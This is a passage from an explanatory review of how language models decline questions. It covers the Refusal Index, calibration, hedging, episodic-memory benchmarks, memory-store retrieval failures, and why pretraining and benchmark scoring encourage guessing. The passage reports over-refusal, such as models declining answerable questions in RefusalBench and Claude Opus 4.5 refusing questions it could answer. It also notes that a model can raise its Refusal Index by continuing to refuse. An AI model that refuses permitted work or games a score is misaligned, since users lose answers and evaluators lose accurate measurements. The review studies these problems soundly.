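An ordinary correlation between the two yes-or-no results would be only 0.34. Pan and colleagues avoid that measure because it depends partly on how many questions the model declines. Their estimate from the hidden quantities should stay the same when the model becomes more or less cautious. It resembles $d'$, which is also meant to measure the separation between two groups independently of the cutoff.

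To check this, they gave five models four sets of instructions that encouraged different amounts of refusal. They compared the scores by coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This coefficient averaged 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.22 for the F-score and 0.19 for accuracy on attempted questions. So telling a model to be cautious made its answers more accurate but barely improved its choice of what to decline. Gemma 3 12B was less stable, with a coefficient of 0.23.

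The index gives a very different ranking from the F-score. These are some of the SimpleQA results.

| Model | Correct | Declined | F-score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.10 | 0.12 |

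Claude 3.5 Haiku ties for the highest index while answering only one question in 50 correctly. This is possible because the index measures only the order in which a model would start declining questions as it became more cautious. The index needs to be reported with an accuracy score, because on its own it could make a nearly useless model look excellent. Qwen3-32B, the only model tested both with and without thinking, scored 0.34 each way. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

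Pan and colleagues also compared the index with refusal rates measured by asking each question 100 times. The two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85 across models. Their claim that the index ranks models consistently has weaker support. Across eight test settings, the agreement between rankings was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random rankings score 0.25. Rankings by F-score had an agreement of 0.90, mostly because the F-score reflects accuracy and refusal rates, which differ greatly between models. With those influences removed, agreement for the F-score fell to 0.39, while agreement for the index changed little, to 0.49. At least one published value is also faulty, because Gemma 3 12B's score of 0.25 lies outside its confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

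### Where the Refusal Index breaks down

The index works only if some questions have true answers. If a tester asks only about invented things, every forced answer is wrong, the right-hand column of the table is empty, and the questions do not vary in difficulty, so refusals cannot correlate with it. The index is also undefined for a model that declines every question or none, and Pan and colleagues' code returns zero in both cases.

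Pan and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested models on passages that either lacked the answer or gave conflicting ones. They worked around it by mixing these questions with an equal number of answerable questions based on Wikipedia. The average score for five models was 0.32 with missing answers and 0.24 with conflicting ones, compared with 0.48 for the Wikipedia questions alone. When a passage supported a false statement but the right answer was still available, the average was 0.56. They conclude that models decline less reliably when the truth is unavailable, perhaps because models rely on partial information to judge what they know. The mixture makes this comparison uncertain because only half the questions came with a passage, and that difference alone might make a model decline more often.

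For invented terms paired with real ones, $d'$ is the more natural measure. The Refusal Index suits real facts that range from well known to obscure, because nobody can say in advance which of them a particular model should decline.

The index depends on the model answering in the second pass. Pan and colleagues count a refusal there as a wrong answer, so a model can score higher by continuing to refuse questions it could answer correctly. In the worked example, if the model kept declining 60 of the 100 questions that it could have answered correctly, those 60 would count as wrong and the index would rise from 0.51 to about 0.74. Pan and colleagues report that most models rarely refuse under the second set of instructions, but a tester should check this for each model. The index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to be equally precise, and it isn't meant for refusals on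 safety grounds.

The table also counts a refusal as justified if the model's forced answer is wrong, even if more thinking would have produced the right one.

### Calibration and the cost of abstaining

A model could decline more selectively if it had a good estimate of its own chance of being right, but calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful for this. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The other assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If they decline whenever their confidence is below 50%, the second model cuts its errors from 40 to 5 and keeps 45 of its 60 correct answers. The first model can only answer every question or none, whatever the threshold, because its confidence is always the same.

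The second model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.81 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the first model's has 0.5. Yona and colleagues find that most values in published tests on factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Their simulated model had an AUROC of 0.71, near the bottom of this range, and had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. They drew its confidence scores for 25,000 answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so poor calibration can't explain the loss of right answers.

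The 5% is a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the simulated model would start with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. After becoming more cautious, it would give 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones and decline the other 590, so about 12% of its answers would be wrong. For only 5% of its answers to be wrong, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers under the same distributions. The 97% depends heavily on the shape the simulation assumes for the distributions at very high confidence, but it shows how much the choice of denominator can matter.

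The better a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the fewer right answers it has to discard to reach the 5% target. At an AUROC of 0.85, Yona and colleagues estimate that it would discard about 28% of them. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95, which they say is far above what any reported method achieves on questions that depend on knowledge. The probes that separated famous names from invented ones did score that high, but telling whether a name is familiar is easier than telling whether a particular answer is right.

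Results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA that Haas and colleagues published in 2025, show a similar trade-off in real models. In Yona and colleagues' plot of these results, most leading models decline few questions and make many errors. The models that are more accurate when they answer decline far more often, so they give fewer right answers overall, and no model scores high on both measures. These models date from 2025, and later results for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that the gap has narrowed. On AA-Omniscience, it answered about 59% of the questions correctly, and only about 7% of its attempts were wrong, assuming few of its answers were partial.

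Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers against errors as the model becomes more cautious. A developer can always report fewer hallucinations by making a model decline to answer more often, but this only moves the model along the curve. A real improvement gives more right answers at the same error rate.

### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that models answer and express doubt instead of declining. If a model is 60% confident and well calibrated on a group of questions, declining them all avoids 40 errors in every 100 but withholds 60 right answers. Hedged answers would give the user those 60 and a reason to check them.

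To check whether a hedge matches the model's confidence in a particular answer, Yona and colleagues measure that confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. For an answer $A$,

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \text{share of repeated answers that contradict } A$$

They compare this with the answer's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, which is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone. Another language model estimates this. For a reply with a single claim, the faithfulness score is

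$$1 - |\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

Suppose a model is asked about the Boardwalk and names Oasis six times out of ten and other bands the rest of the time. Its confidence in Oasis is 0.6. The answer "It was Oasis" might have a decisiveness of 1, which gives a faithfulness of 0.6. "It was probably Oasis" might have a decisiveness of 0.7, which gives a faithfulness of 0.9. The summary score weights each level of confidence equally, so that a model can't score well just because it is usually confident. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence then scores 0.5. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their hedges are only weakly related to their confidence.

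Yona and colleagues think this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model would only need to report its own confidence, whether or not its answer is true. This also limits what hedging can do, because if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its confidence is 1 and an unhedged answer counts as perfectly faithful. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. Errors like naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace may often be honest mistakes, since they come from a strong association.

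One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without hedging the rest of the answer. That would make hedging less annoying, but tests with users are needed to show whether people use such warnings well. Another objection is that work on hedging could distract developers from making models more knowledgeable. This seems weak, since developers have strong reasons to do that anyway, and a more knowledgeable model will still have limits.

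A more serious objection is that models may already represent which answers are true, so researchers should look for better ways to extract this information before settling for hedges. Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge with probes, which gives the objection some support. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for the full range of obscure facts, and point out that probes trained on one kind of question often fail on others. Neither side has shown how much more information better probes could extract, but models can hedge in the meantime.

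Hedging is also hard to score. SimpleQA's grading rules ignore it, so "It was probably Blur" gets the same grade as "It was definitely Blur". A model can earn credit for hedging under a faithfulness score, but it could earn some of that credit through a simple habit, such as hedging whenever a name looks rare. Yona and colleagues warn that researchers would then be measuring writing style rather than awareness of uncertainty.

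Hedging is most justified when the model has a reasonable chance of being right, as with the Boardwalk. A definition of "entermolecule chemistry" has no such chance, so adding "probably" makes the reply less misleading but doesn't preserve a right answer. The model would serve the user better by saying it doesn't know the term.

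## Testing memory for episodes the model never encountered

Some questions are about an episode, which is an event tied to a time, a place and the people who took part. Oasis's first gig at the Boardwalk was an episode, and so is a dinner that a user mentioned to a chatbot last month. Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025), in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, write an event as

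$$(t, s, ent, c)$$

where $t$ is the time, $s$ the place, $ent$ the set of participants and $c$ what happened. A question gives some of these elements and asks for the others. If no event fits the elements given, the model should give a negative answer.

A model could hold an episode in its weights, its current prompt or an external store, and the evidence that an episode never happened is different in each case. The weights may contain episodes from the training text, but they don't change during a conversation. A model without a memory store therefore can't know what a user told it last week, and "I can't see our earlier conversations" is a better reply than "you never told me that". For episodes from the training text, testers have to use the same indirect methods as for other facts.

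If the episode should be in the prompt, a tester can read the prompt to check. A tester can also read an external store, but a missing entry doesn't prove that the episode never happened, because the system may not have saved it.

### A word list and 32 cues

In a memory experiment, an episode can be as simple as a word appearing in a list. *Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) adapted a test by the psychologist Endel Tulving for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The model received 48 common English words to remember and then 32 cues, one at a time. Eight cues were words from the list, eight were associated with list words, eight rhymed with list words and eight were unrelated. In the recognition task, the model had to decide whether each cue was in the list.

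In the immediate version, every prompt contained the whole list. In the delayed version, the list appeared only at the start of a conversation and the cues followed in later turns. The table shows how often Mistral 7B and the people in Tulving's experiment said that a cue was in the list.

| Cue | People, immediate | People, delayed | Mistral 7B, immediate | Mistral 7B, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
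| Word from the list | 78% | 71% | 100% | 46% |
| Associated word | 15% | 20% | 0% | 47% |
| Rhyming word | 9% | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| Unrelated word | 8% | 18% | 0% | 41% |

Sensitivity, $d'$, can be calculated from acceptances as well as rejections. For the unrelated words in the delayed test, it is

$$\text{people: } z(0.71) - z(0.18) \approx 1.47 \qquad \text{Mistral 7B: } z(0.46) - z(0.41) \approx 0.13$$

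With the associated words as foils, the values are 1.40 for people and −0.03 for the model. With the rhyming words, they are 1.59 and −0.10. The model was therefore more or less guessing in the delayed test.

This result is strange because the list should still have been in the conversation. When Chauvet asked for each word in order after the delay, the model answered from some other list, which in one run consisted entirely of fruits. Chauvet considers the length of the context as a possible cause, and a model that never received the list would behave in much the same way. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave a later version of Mistral 7B a list of 120 words. It accepted the studied words and rejected every related word that was not on the list. Chauvet's delayed result may therefore reflect that set-up more than what small models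 can remember from a conversation.

The recall task shows how a model can appear to remember an episode when it doesn't. The model had to name a list word that the cue brought to mind, or say "none". In the delayed test, it named a list word for 40% of associated cues, compared with 37% for people. But when the cue was itself a list word, the model never named a list word, while people did so 60% of the time. Chauvet noticed that the model mostly replied with common associates of the cue, whether or not they were in the list. Some of the cues were words the model had given earlier as associates of the list words, so it could often name a list word without remembering the list. To check for this, a tester could present the same cues after a different list and count how often the model still names words from the original one.

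### Familiar parts in new combinations

A word that wasn't in the list is easy to reject if the model can detect that it is new. Most false episodes are harder because their parts are familiar. For example, a user may have had dinner with Priya in March and with Tom in May, then ask about a dinner with Priya in May. The record contains the name, the month and the activity, but no episode combines all three.

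Cao and colleagues tested foils of this kind. In their simpler experiments, the model studied sentences that each placed a person in a location. If it had studied "The lawyer is in the park" and "The tailor is in the bank", a foil could be "Is the lawyer in the bank?" The model has seen both the lawyer and the bank, so to answer correctly it has to remember which person was in which place.

For their largest experiment, Cao and colleagues invented names for objects and places so that GPT-4.1 couldn't rely on earlier associations. They varied how many studied pairs each name appeared in, which psychologists call its fan, from 1 to 20. In each of five runs, the model studied 980 pairs and then judged those pairs and 980 recombined ones. They counted a pair as accepted if the model gave "old" a higher probability than "new".

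| | Each name in 1 pair | Each name in 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Recombined pairs accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |

When names recurred often, the model still accepted nearly all the studied pairs, but it also accepted about half of the pairs it had never seen. Calculated from these rates, $d'$ fell from about 2.8 to 2.2, and the bias towards accepting rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. The increase in bias is the clearer effect, because $d'$ did not fall steadily across the seven levels of fan.

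One explanation is that the model judges a pair partly by how well it matches everything in the list. If a name appears in 20 studied pairs, any new pair containing that name partly matches all 20. A familiar name similarly misled Claude 3.5 Haiku on the question about Karpathy. People make the same mistake. In an experiment published by Reder and Ross in 1983, false acceptances rose from 9% for items with one association to 22% for items with four.

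Completely new items were much easier for GPT-4.1 to reject. In the experiment with word lists, it accepted 5.3% of unstudied words and 11.4% of unstudied words that were closely related to the list. These rates aren't directly comparable with the rates for pairs, because the lists were much shorter. List length clearly matters, since accuracy was 99.1% with only 32 person-location pairs and a fan of 1. In the largest experiment, the model also accepted more foils as the test went on, from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280, by which time the conversation was much longer. A short test could therefore miss a problem that appears in long conversations.

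Foils are also necessary for estimating how much someone remembers. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, had people read stories and then decide whether particular clauses had been in them. A language model wrote the foils, which had to be plausible enough that a reader who had forgotten a real clause would be equally likely to accept a false one. If $P_h$ is the share of real clauses accepted and $P_f$ the share of foils accepted, the share of clauses remembered is

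$$\frac{P_h - P_f}{1 - P_f}$$

By this formula, the model in Cao and colleagues' results remembered 96% of pairs at a fan of 1 and 97% at a fan of 20. Its memory therefore did not get worse by this measure, and it only guessed "yes" more often. The formula assumes that a remembered item is always recognized and that every other answer is a guess, while $d'$ assumes that familiarity varies by degrees, so the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether memory got worse. Either way, a user would see the model confirm many episodes that never happened.

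### Books of invented events

Huet and colleagues test memory for whole events instead of words or pairs. They drew dates, places, people and activities from fixed lists, combined them into events, and had a language model write a chapter about each one. The longer of their two main books has 200 chapters and about 103,000 tokens. Because the events share people and places, a question about a person may match one chapter, several or none.

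Of the 686 questions about this book, 180 match no event, so the right answer is an empty list. Some name a person or place that isn't in the book, while others combine real elements in a way that no chapter does. For example, a question might ask what someone did at a place that only other characters visited.

Huet and colleagues gave models the book in three ways, by putting it in the prompt, storing it in a database from which a search supplied relevant paragraphs, or training the model further on questions and answers about it. The scores below are F-scores from 0 to 1 for simple recall questions. For questions that match no event, the F-score amounts to the share for which the model correctly returned nothing.

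| Model | Where the book is | No matching event | One matching event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | prompt | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | external store | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | weights | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | prompt | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | external store | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| o1-mini | prompt | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The first three rows compare GPT-4o-mini with three kinds of memory. After further training, the model gave the best answers about events that happened but invented an answer to every question about events that didn't. Both results are explained by the training, which used only questions with one matching event, including those in the test. The model had therefore learned many of the answers but had seen no questions without a matching event. This shows what can go wrong when developers add facts to a model's weights without negative examples, but not that a model with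 facts stored in its weights can't give negative answers.

The o1-mini row shows that a model can score well on events that never happened and still have poor memory. It had the best score on those events, but it hardly ever found the ones that did happen. All these models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better on a book of this size. Huet and colleagues also made a version with 2,000 chapters, which *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) used to test a memory system on a longer record.

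*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order* (2024) found a similar difference in how well models recall the order of passages from a book. Models did well when the relevant text was in the prompt and less well when they had seen the book only in training.

Models may decline the wrong questions even when all the evidence is in the prompt. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) started with questions that strong models answered correctly from a supplied text, then altered the question or the text. Some changes removed crucial information, while others made the question assume something the text contradicted, such as the existence of a company's "Mars division". Models had to choose a code for their reason for declining, and they got no credit if they reported missing information when the premise was false.

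When the evidence came from several documents, even the leading models tested gave the right reason for declining less than half the time, and some models declined over 60% of the questions they should have answered. Requiring a reason makes the test harder, but for questions about episodes, the reason can show whether the model has assumed the episode happened. "The notes don't mention where you ate" implies that the dinner took place, while "the notes don't mention a dinner with Priya" doesn't.

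### Questions about past conversations

For chatbots, the most common episodes are things that users said earlier. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests five memory abilities, including abstention, with 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. According to *ENGRAM* (2025), a history in the standard version has about 115,000 tokens. *DeferMem* (2026) describes a larger version with about 500 conversations and 1.5 million tokens per question.

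Only 30 of the questions test abstention. They are versions of other questions, altered to rest on a false premise. For example, if a user had talked about a cat, the model might be asked for the name of the user's dog. Such a question works like a recombined foil because the history contains related material that could lead the model to answer.

Thirty questions are too few to separate systems with similar scores. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±14 points. The score also depends on the instructions. *CALM* (2026), which uses the benchmark to compare memory systems, includes a warning in its prompt that some questions may be unanswerable and an instruction to admit when information is unavailable. The comparison is fair if all the systems receive the same prompt, but the results may not apply to a chatbot without such a warning.

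LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations, has many more unanswerable questions. Of its 1,986 questions, 446 are "adversarial", and the correct answer to these is that no information is available. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare its own memory system with two others, Graphiti and Mem0. Precision is the share of a system's refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it refused. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

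| System | Refusals | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 954 | 39% | 84% | 38% | 1.3 |
| Mem0 | 90 | 40% | 8% | 4% | 0.4 |
| REMem | 344 | 73% | 57% | 6% | 1.7 |

Graphiti refused nearly half of all the questions and Mem0 fewer than 5%, but their precision is almost the same. A system that refused at random would have a precision of about 22%, so neither is much help to a user who wants to know whether a refusal is justified. REMem was better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, but it still answered 43% of the unanswerable ones. Shu and colleagues also counted any failure to produce an answer as a refusal, so some of Graphiti's 954 refusals may have been malfunctions.

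These scores can't show why a system refused an answerable question. It may never have saved the relevant message, or it may have saved the message but failed to find it. The model may also reply that no information is available even when the search has found the evidence, as happened in 18 of the 100 REMem errors that Shu and colleagues read.

### Checking the store

With an external store, a tester can find out which of these explanations is right. Suppose an assistant keeps notes on earlier conversations. When it gets a question, it searches the notes and adds the best matches to the prompt. A user asks, "Where did Priya and I have dinner in May?" and the assistant replies, "I have no record of that dinner."

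| What happened | In the old conversations? | In the store? | In the search results? | Is the reply true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user never mentioned such a dinner | no | no | no | yes |
| The user mentioned it, but the assistant never saved it | yes | no | no | yes |
| The assistant saved it, but the search missed it | yes | yes | no | no |
| The search found it, but the model ignored it | yes | yes | yes | no |

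The tester first looks for the dinner in the memory store. If it isn't there, the tester checks the old conversations to see whether the user ever mentioned it. If it is there, the tester checks the search results to see whether the model received it. Depending on the failure, the developer may have to change what the assistant saves, how it searches or how the model uses the results. A tester can't make these checks on a fact stored in a model's weights.

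The assistant sees less than the tester because many memory systems search by similarity and return only a fixed number of the closest notes. The model therefore gets notes even if none are relevant. If the user asks about a dinner that never took place, the model may get notes about the March dinner with Priya and the May dinner with Tom. It then has to recognize that neither one fits, which GPT-4.1 often failed to do in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

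Finding nothing in a search is also weak evidence that an episode never happened. Suppose an assistant saves 90% of the dinners that users mention, and its search finds 80% of those it has saved. The search then finds 72% of real dinners and misses 28%. If four out of five questions are about real dinners, the odds that a dinner was real are 4 to 1 before the search. After the search finds nothing, they fall to 4 × 0.28, or about 1.1 to 1, so the dinner is still slightly more likely than not to be real. If the assistant instead reads the whole store and finds nothing, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, a 29% chance that the dinner was real. In either case, the assistant could fairly say "I have no record of that", but it would not have enough evidence to say "you didn't have dinner with Priya".

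In *LMEB*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the search step alone with 30 of the embedding models that such systems use to compare a question with stored text. The best scores were 70.9 out of 100 for episodes and 59.6 for conversations, on a measure that is higher when relevant memories rank near the top. Failed searches are therefore a plausible cause of many false "no record" replies.

### Benchmarks that separate the failures

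Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, compared what a system stores with what its search can find. They simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden details, such as a skill, a preference or a past event that had shaped their decisions. The users revealed these details indirectly while an assistant helped them with ordinary tasks. Another model then tried to infer each detail, first from everything in the assistant's store and then from only the five notes its search returned. A score of 1 means full recovery.

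| Memory system | Past events, whole store | Past events, five notes | Preferences, whole store | Preferences, five notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message saved word for word | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| A-Mem | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mem0 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Past events were the hardest details to recover, and recovery usually fell more for them than for preferences when the reader had only five notes. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because an event's meaning depends on the connection between what happened, when it came up and what it led to. A note can preserve the event but lose that connection. Across all types of detail, the reader recovered 961 of 1,550 from Mem0's whole store but only 628 from the five notes. The normal search therefore missed about a third of what the store could supply.

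Details missing from the whole-store results may still have been saved. One of the systems saved every message, so its store contained everything its users said. The reader still failed to recover many details, and Ma and colleagues attributed 481 of these failures to memory. Some must have come from the reader, or from hints too slight to interpret. When people checked 30 cases that the automatic method had classified as memory failures, they agreed in only 22 that the user had revealed enough. Reading the whole store can also be impractical. A fifth system saved so much text that it no longer fitted into the reader's prompt, and its score fell to 0.13.

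*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) separates the failures by giving the model better and better evidence. Let $a_{\text{normal}}$ be its accuracy with ordinary search, $a_{\text{stored}}$ its accuracy when the tester supplies the right stored items, and $a_{\text{raw}}$ its accuracy with the original history. The total loss then splits into three parts:

$$1 - a_{\text{normal}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{stored}} - a_{\text{normal}})}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{raw}} - a_{\text{stored}})}_{\text{storage}} + \underbrace{(1 - a_{\text{raw}})}_{\text{model}}$$

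For a system that stored passages of the original text, supplying the right passages raised accuracy from 0.53–0.56 to 0.88–0.95, and search accounted for 81% of the loss in accuracy. For a system that stored notes, search accounted for only 6%. So a false "no record" would usually come from a failed search in the first system, but not in the second.

Other benchmarks separate some of the cases and merge others. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) distinguishes stored memories that never reached the model from those that reached it but weren't used properly. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) also counts retrieved but unused evidence separately, but its category for missing evidence doesn't show whether the system had stored it. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) groups memories that the search missed with those that the system hadn't stored in enough detail. This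 grouping makes negative answers hard to judge, because "I have no record of that" is false if the search missed a stored memory but may be true if the system hadn't stored enough detail. According to Ma and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, LongMemEval doesn't separate storage from search either.

The model itself often causes the failure. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61% to 62% of the errors across three memory systems happened after the search had found the relevant memory. The share varied widely by system and task, and on some tasks LightMem and SuperMemory failed mainly because their searches missed the relevant memory. *Mem2ActBench* found that as memory systems improve, a growing share of errors involves evidence that the model received but didn't use, although failed searches remain the largest category.

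A search can also return a version of a memory too vague to support a firm "no". In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a system learned that Amara writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question was whether she would write one from a faraway resort. The search returned a note that she writes them "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "Maybe", even though the store had enough information for a definite no.

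How the user asks also affects whether the search succeeds. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested recall of facts that systems had stored 38 conversations earlier. Most systems recalled them almost perfectly when asked directly. When a question made a fact relevant without mentioning it, the fact reached the model in at most 12% of runs. One system could report a user's tree-nut allergy on request but recommended macarons, which contain almonds, when the user didn't mention the allergy. A tester who asks only direct questions would miss this failure.

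These categories all describe failures to use something the user said. To test negative answers, a tester can delete one entry from the memory store and ask the same question again. The wording is the same both times, so it gives no clue about whether the entry exists. If the assistant names the restaurant when the entry is there and says it has no record after the deletion, its negative answer depends on what is in memory. If it says "no record" both times, the search results from the first run show whether it failed to find the entry or found it and didn't use it.

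## Why models answer when they should decline

A model with nothing relevant in its weights, prompt or search results will often answer anyway. Some of the pressure to answer comes from training, and some from the test conditions. Both affect the score, so a tester has to work out which of them a result reflects.

### How pretraining leads to invented facts

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Text about someone's birthday normally gives the date, so a model that imitates such text well also gives a date, even for a person who never appeared in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this observation to derive a lower limit on how often a pretrained model is wrong.

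The limit depends on the singleton rate. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, leaving aside any examples that reply "I don't know". If $S$ is the set of singletons and $N$ is the number of training examples, the singleton rate is

$$\text{sr} = \frac{|S|}{N}$$

Suppose a model trains on ten statements of people's birthdays. Six are about Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and the other two are about people whose birthdays each appear only once, in an obituary. The singleton rate, the share of statements about people who appear only once, is 2/10, or 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how often something new will turn up, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people who weren't in the training data. The model can't work out their birthdays, so any date it gives has a 1 in 365 chance of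 being right.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With ten examples, the third term is so large that the lower limit falls below zero. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the model must be wrong at least 8% of the time given a million examples, and at least 18% given 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get close to this limit, with an error rate of just over 20% for 100 million examples.

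$\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and how often those answers occur in the training text. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but if 90% of the training examples give a date, its $\delta$ is 0.9 and the limit no longer applies. Pretraining discourages a large $\delta$, because the model could predict the text better by scaling the probabilities above $1/|E|$ up or down.

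An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not cover questions or the reply "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions from this proof: calibrated models must hallucinate to some extent, and their hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts missing from the training data. Nearly any language model gives some probability to a false statement, so the second conclusion is the useful one for testers.

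The limit assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. A benchmark of obscure subjects contains far more unseen facts, so the limit doesn't carry over directly to benchmark scores. Models can also get singletons right without contradicting the limit. A model could remember every singleton and still err on people absent from its training data, and OLMo 2 did much better than chance on names that appeared once in its training data.

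Many errors have causes other than a fact's rarity in the training data. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles get mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once in that data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent such facts poorly. A model could also invent a reference because it fails to recall one it has learned.

The limit applies only to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to all others. Later training can make a language model more likely to say it doesn't know, as the default refusals of Claude 3.5 Haiku show.

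### Why guessing pays

Later training may be able to teach a model to decline, but many models still guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) blame the way developers measure progress in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of their earlier work. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers would score one point on average, while a model that declines all 365 would score none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

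Penalties for wrong answers remove the incentive to make guesses that are probably wrong, and partial credit for a refusal has the same effect. If a refusal earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, the same threshold as with a three-point penalty for wrong answers. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as two.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric.

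The test of this idea used SimpleQA and a check against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and declines if they are inconsistent. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention how answers would be scored. Percentages are of all questions and are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
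|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check is quite selective. Per 100 questions, it removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and seven of its right ones. Declining the same number at random would have removed 17 wrong answers and about 20 right ones. But the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

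With an open rubric, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. When the rubric required a guess, the check was used instead to choose the better of the two answers. The rubric also helped without the check, as GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 with a stated penalty of one point. When the rubric gave no credit for refusals, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 37%, which suggests that about a quarter of its usual refusals were over-refusals.

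The results also suggest that incentives are only part of the problem. Even with stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models misjudged their chances of being right. Without the check, they scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question. The experiment also shows only what benchmark scores reward, not how developers respond to them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are less realistic, since users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could also learn to be careful only when the prompt includes a rubric, so testers should include questions without one.

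### What fine-tuning teaches about unfamiliar questions

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of example replies. Katie Kang and colleagues showed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that a model's answers to unfamiliar queries tend to imitate the replies paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. If those replies state facts the model never learned, it learns to answer unfamiliar questions with confident statements, whereas if they say "I don't know", it learns to decline.

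Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied a related risk in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. A tester who compares a model before and after fine-tuning could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on when training stopped. In an extreme case, Huet's experiment with a book of invented events, fine-tuning without negative examples left the model unable to decline.

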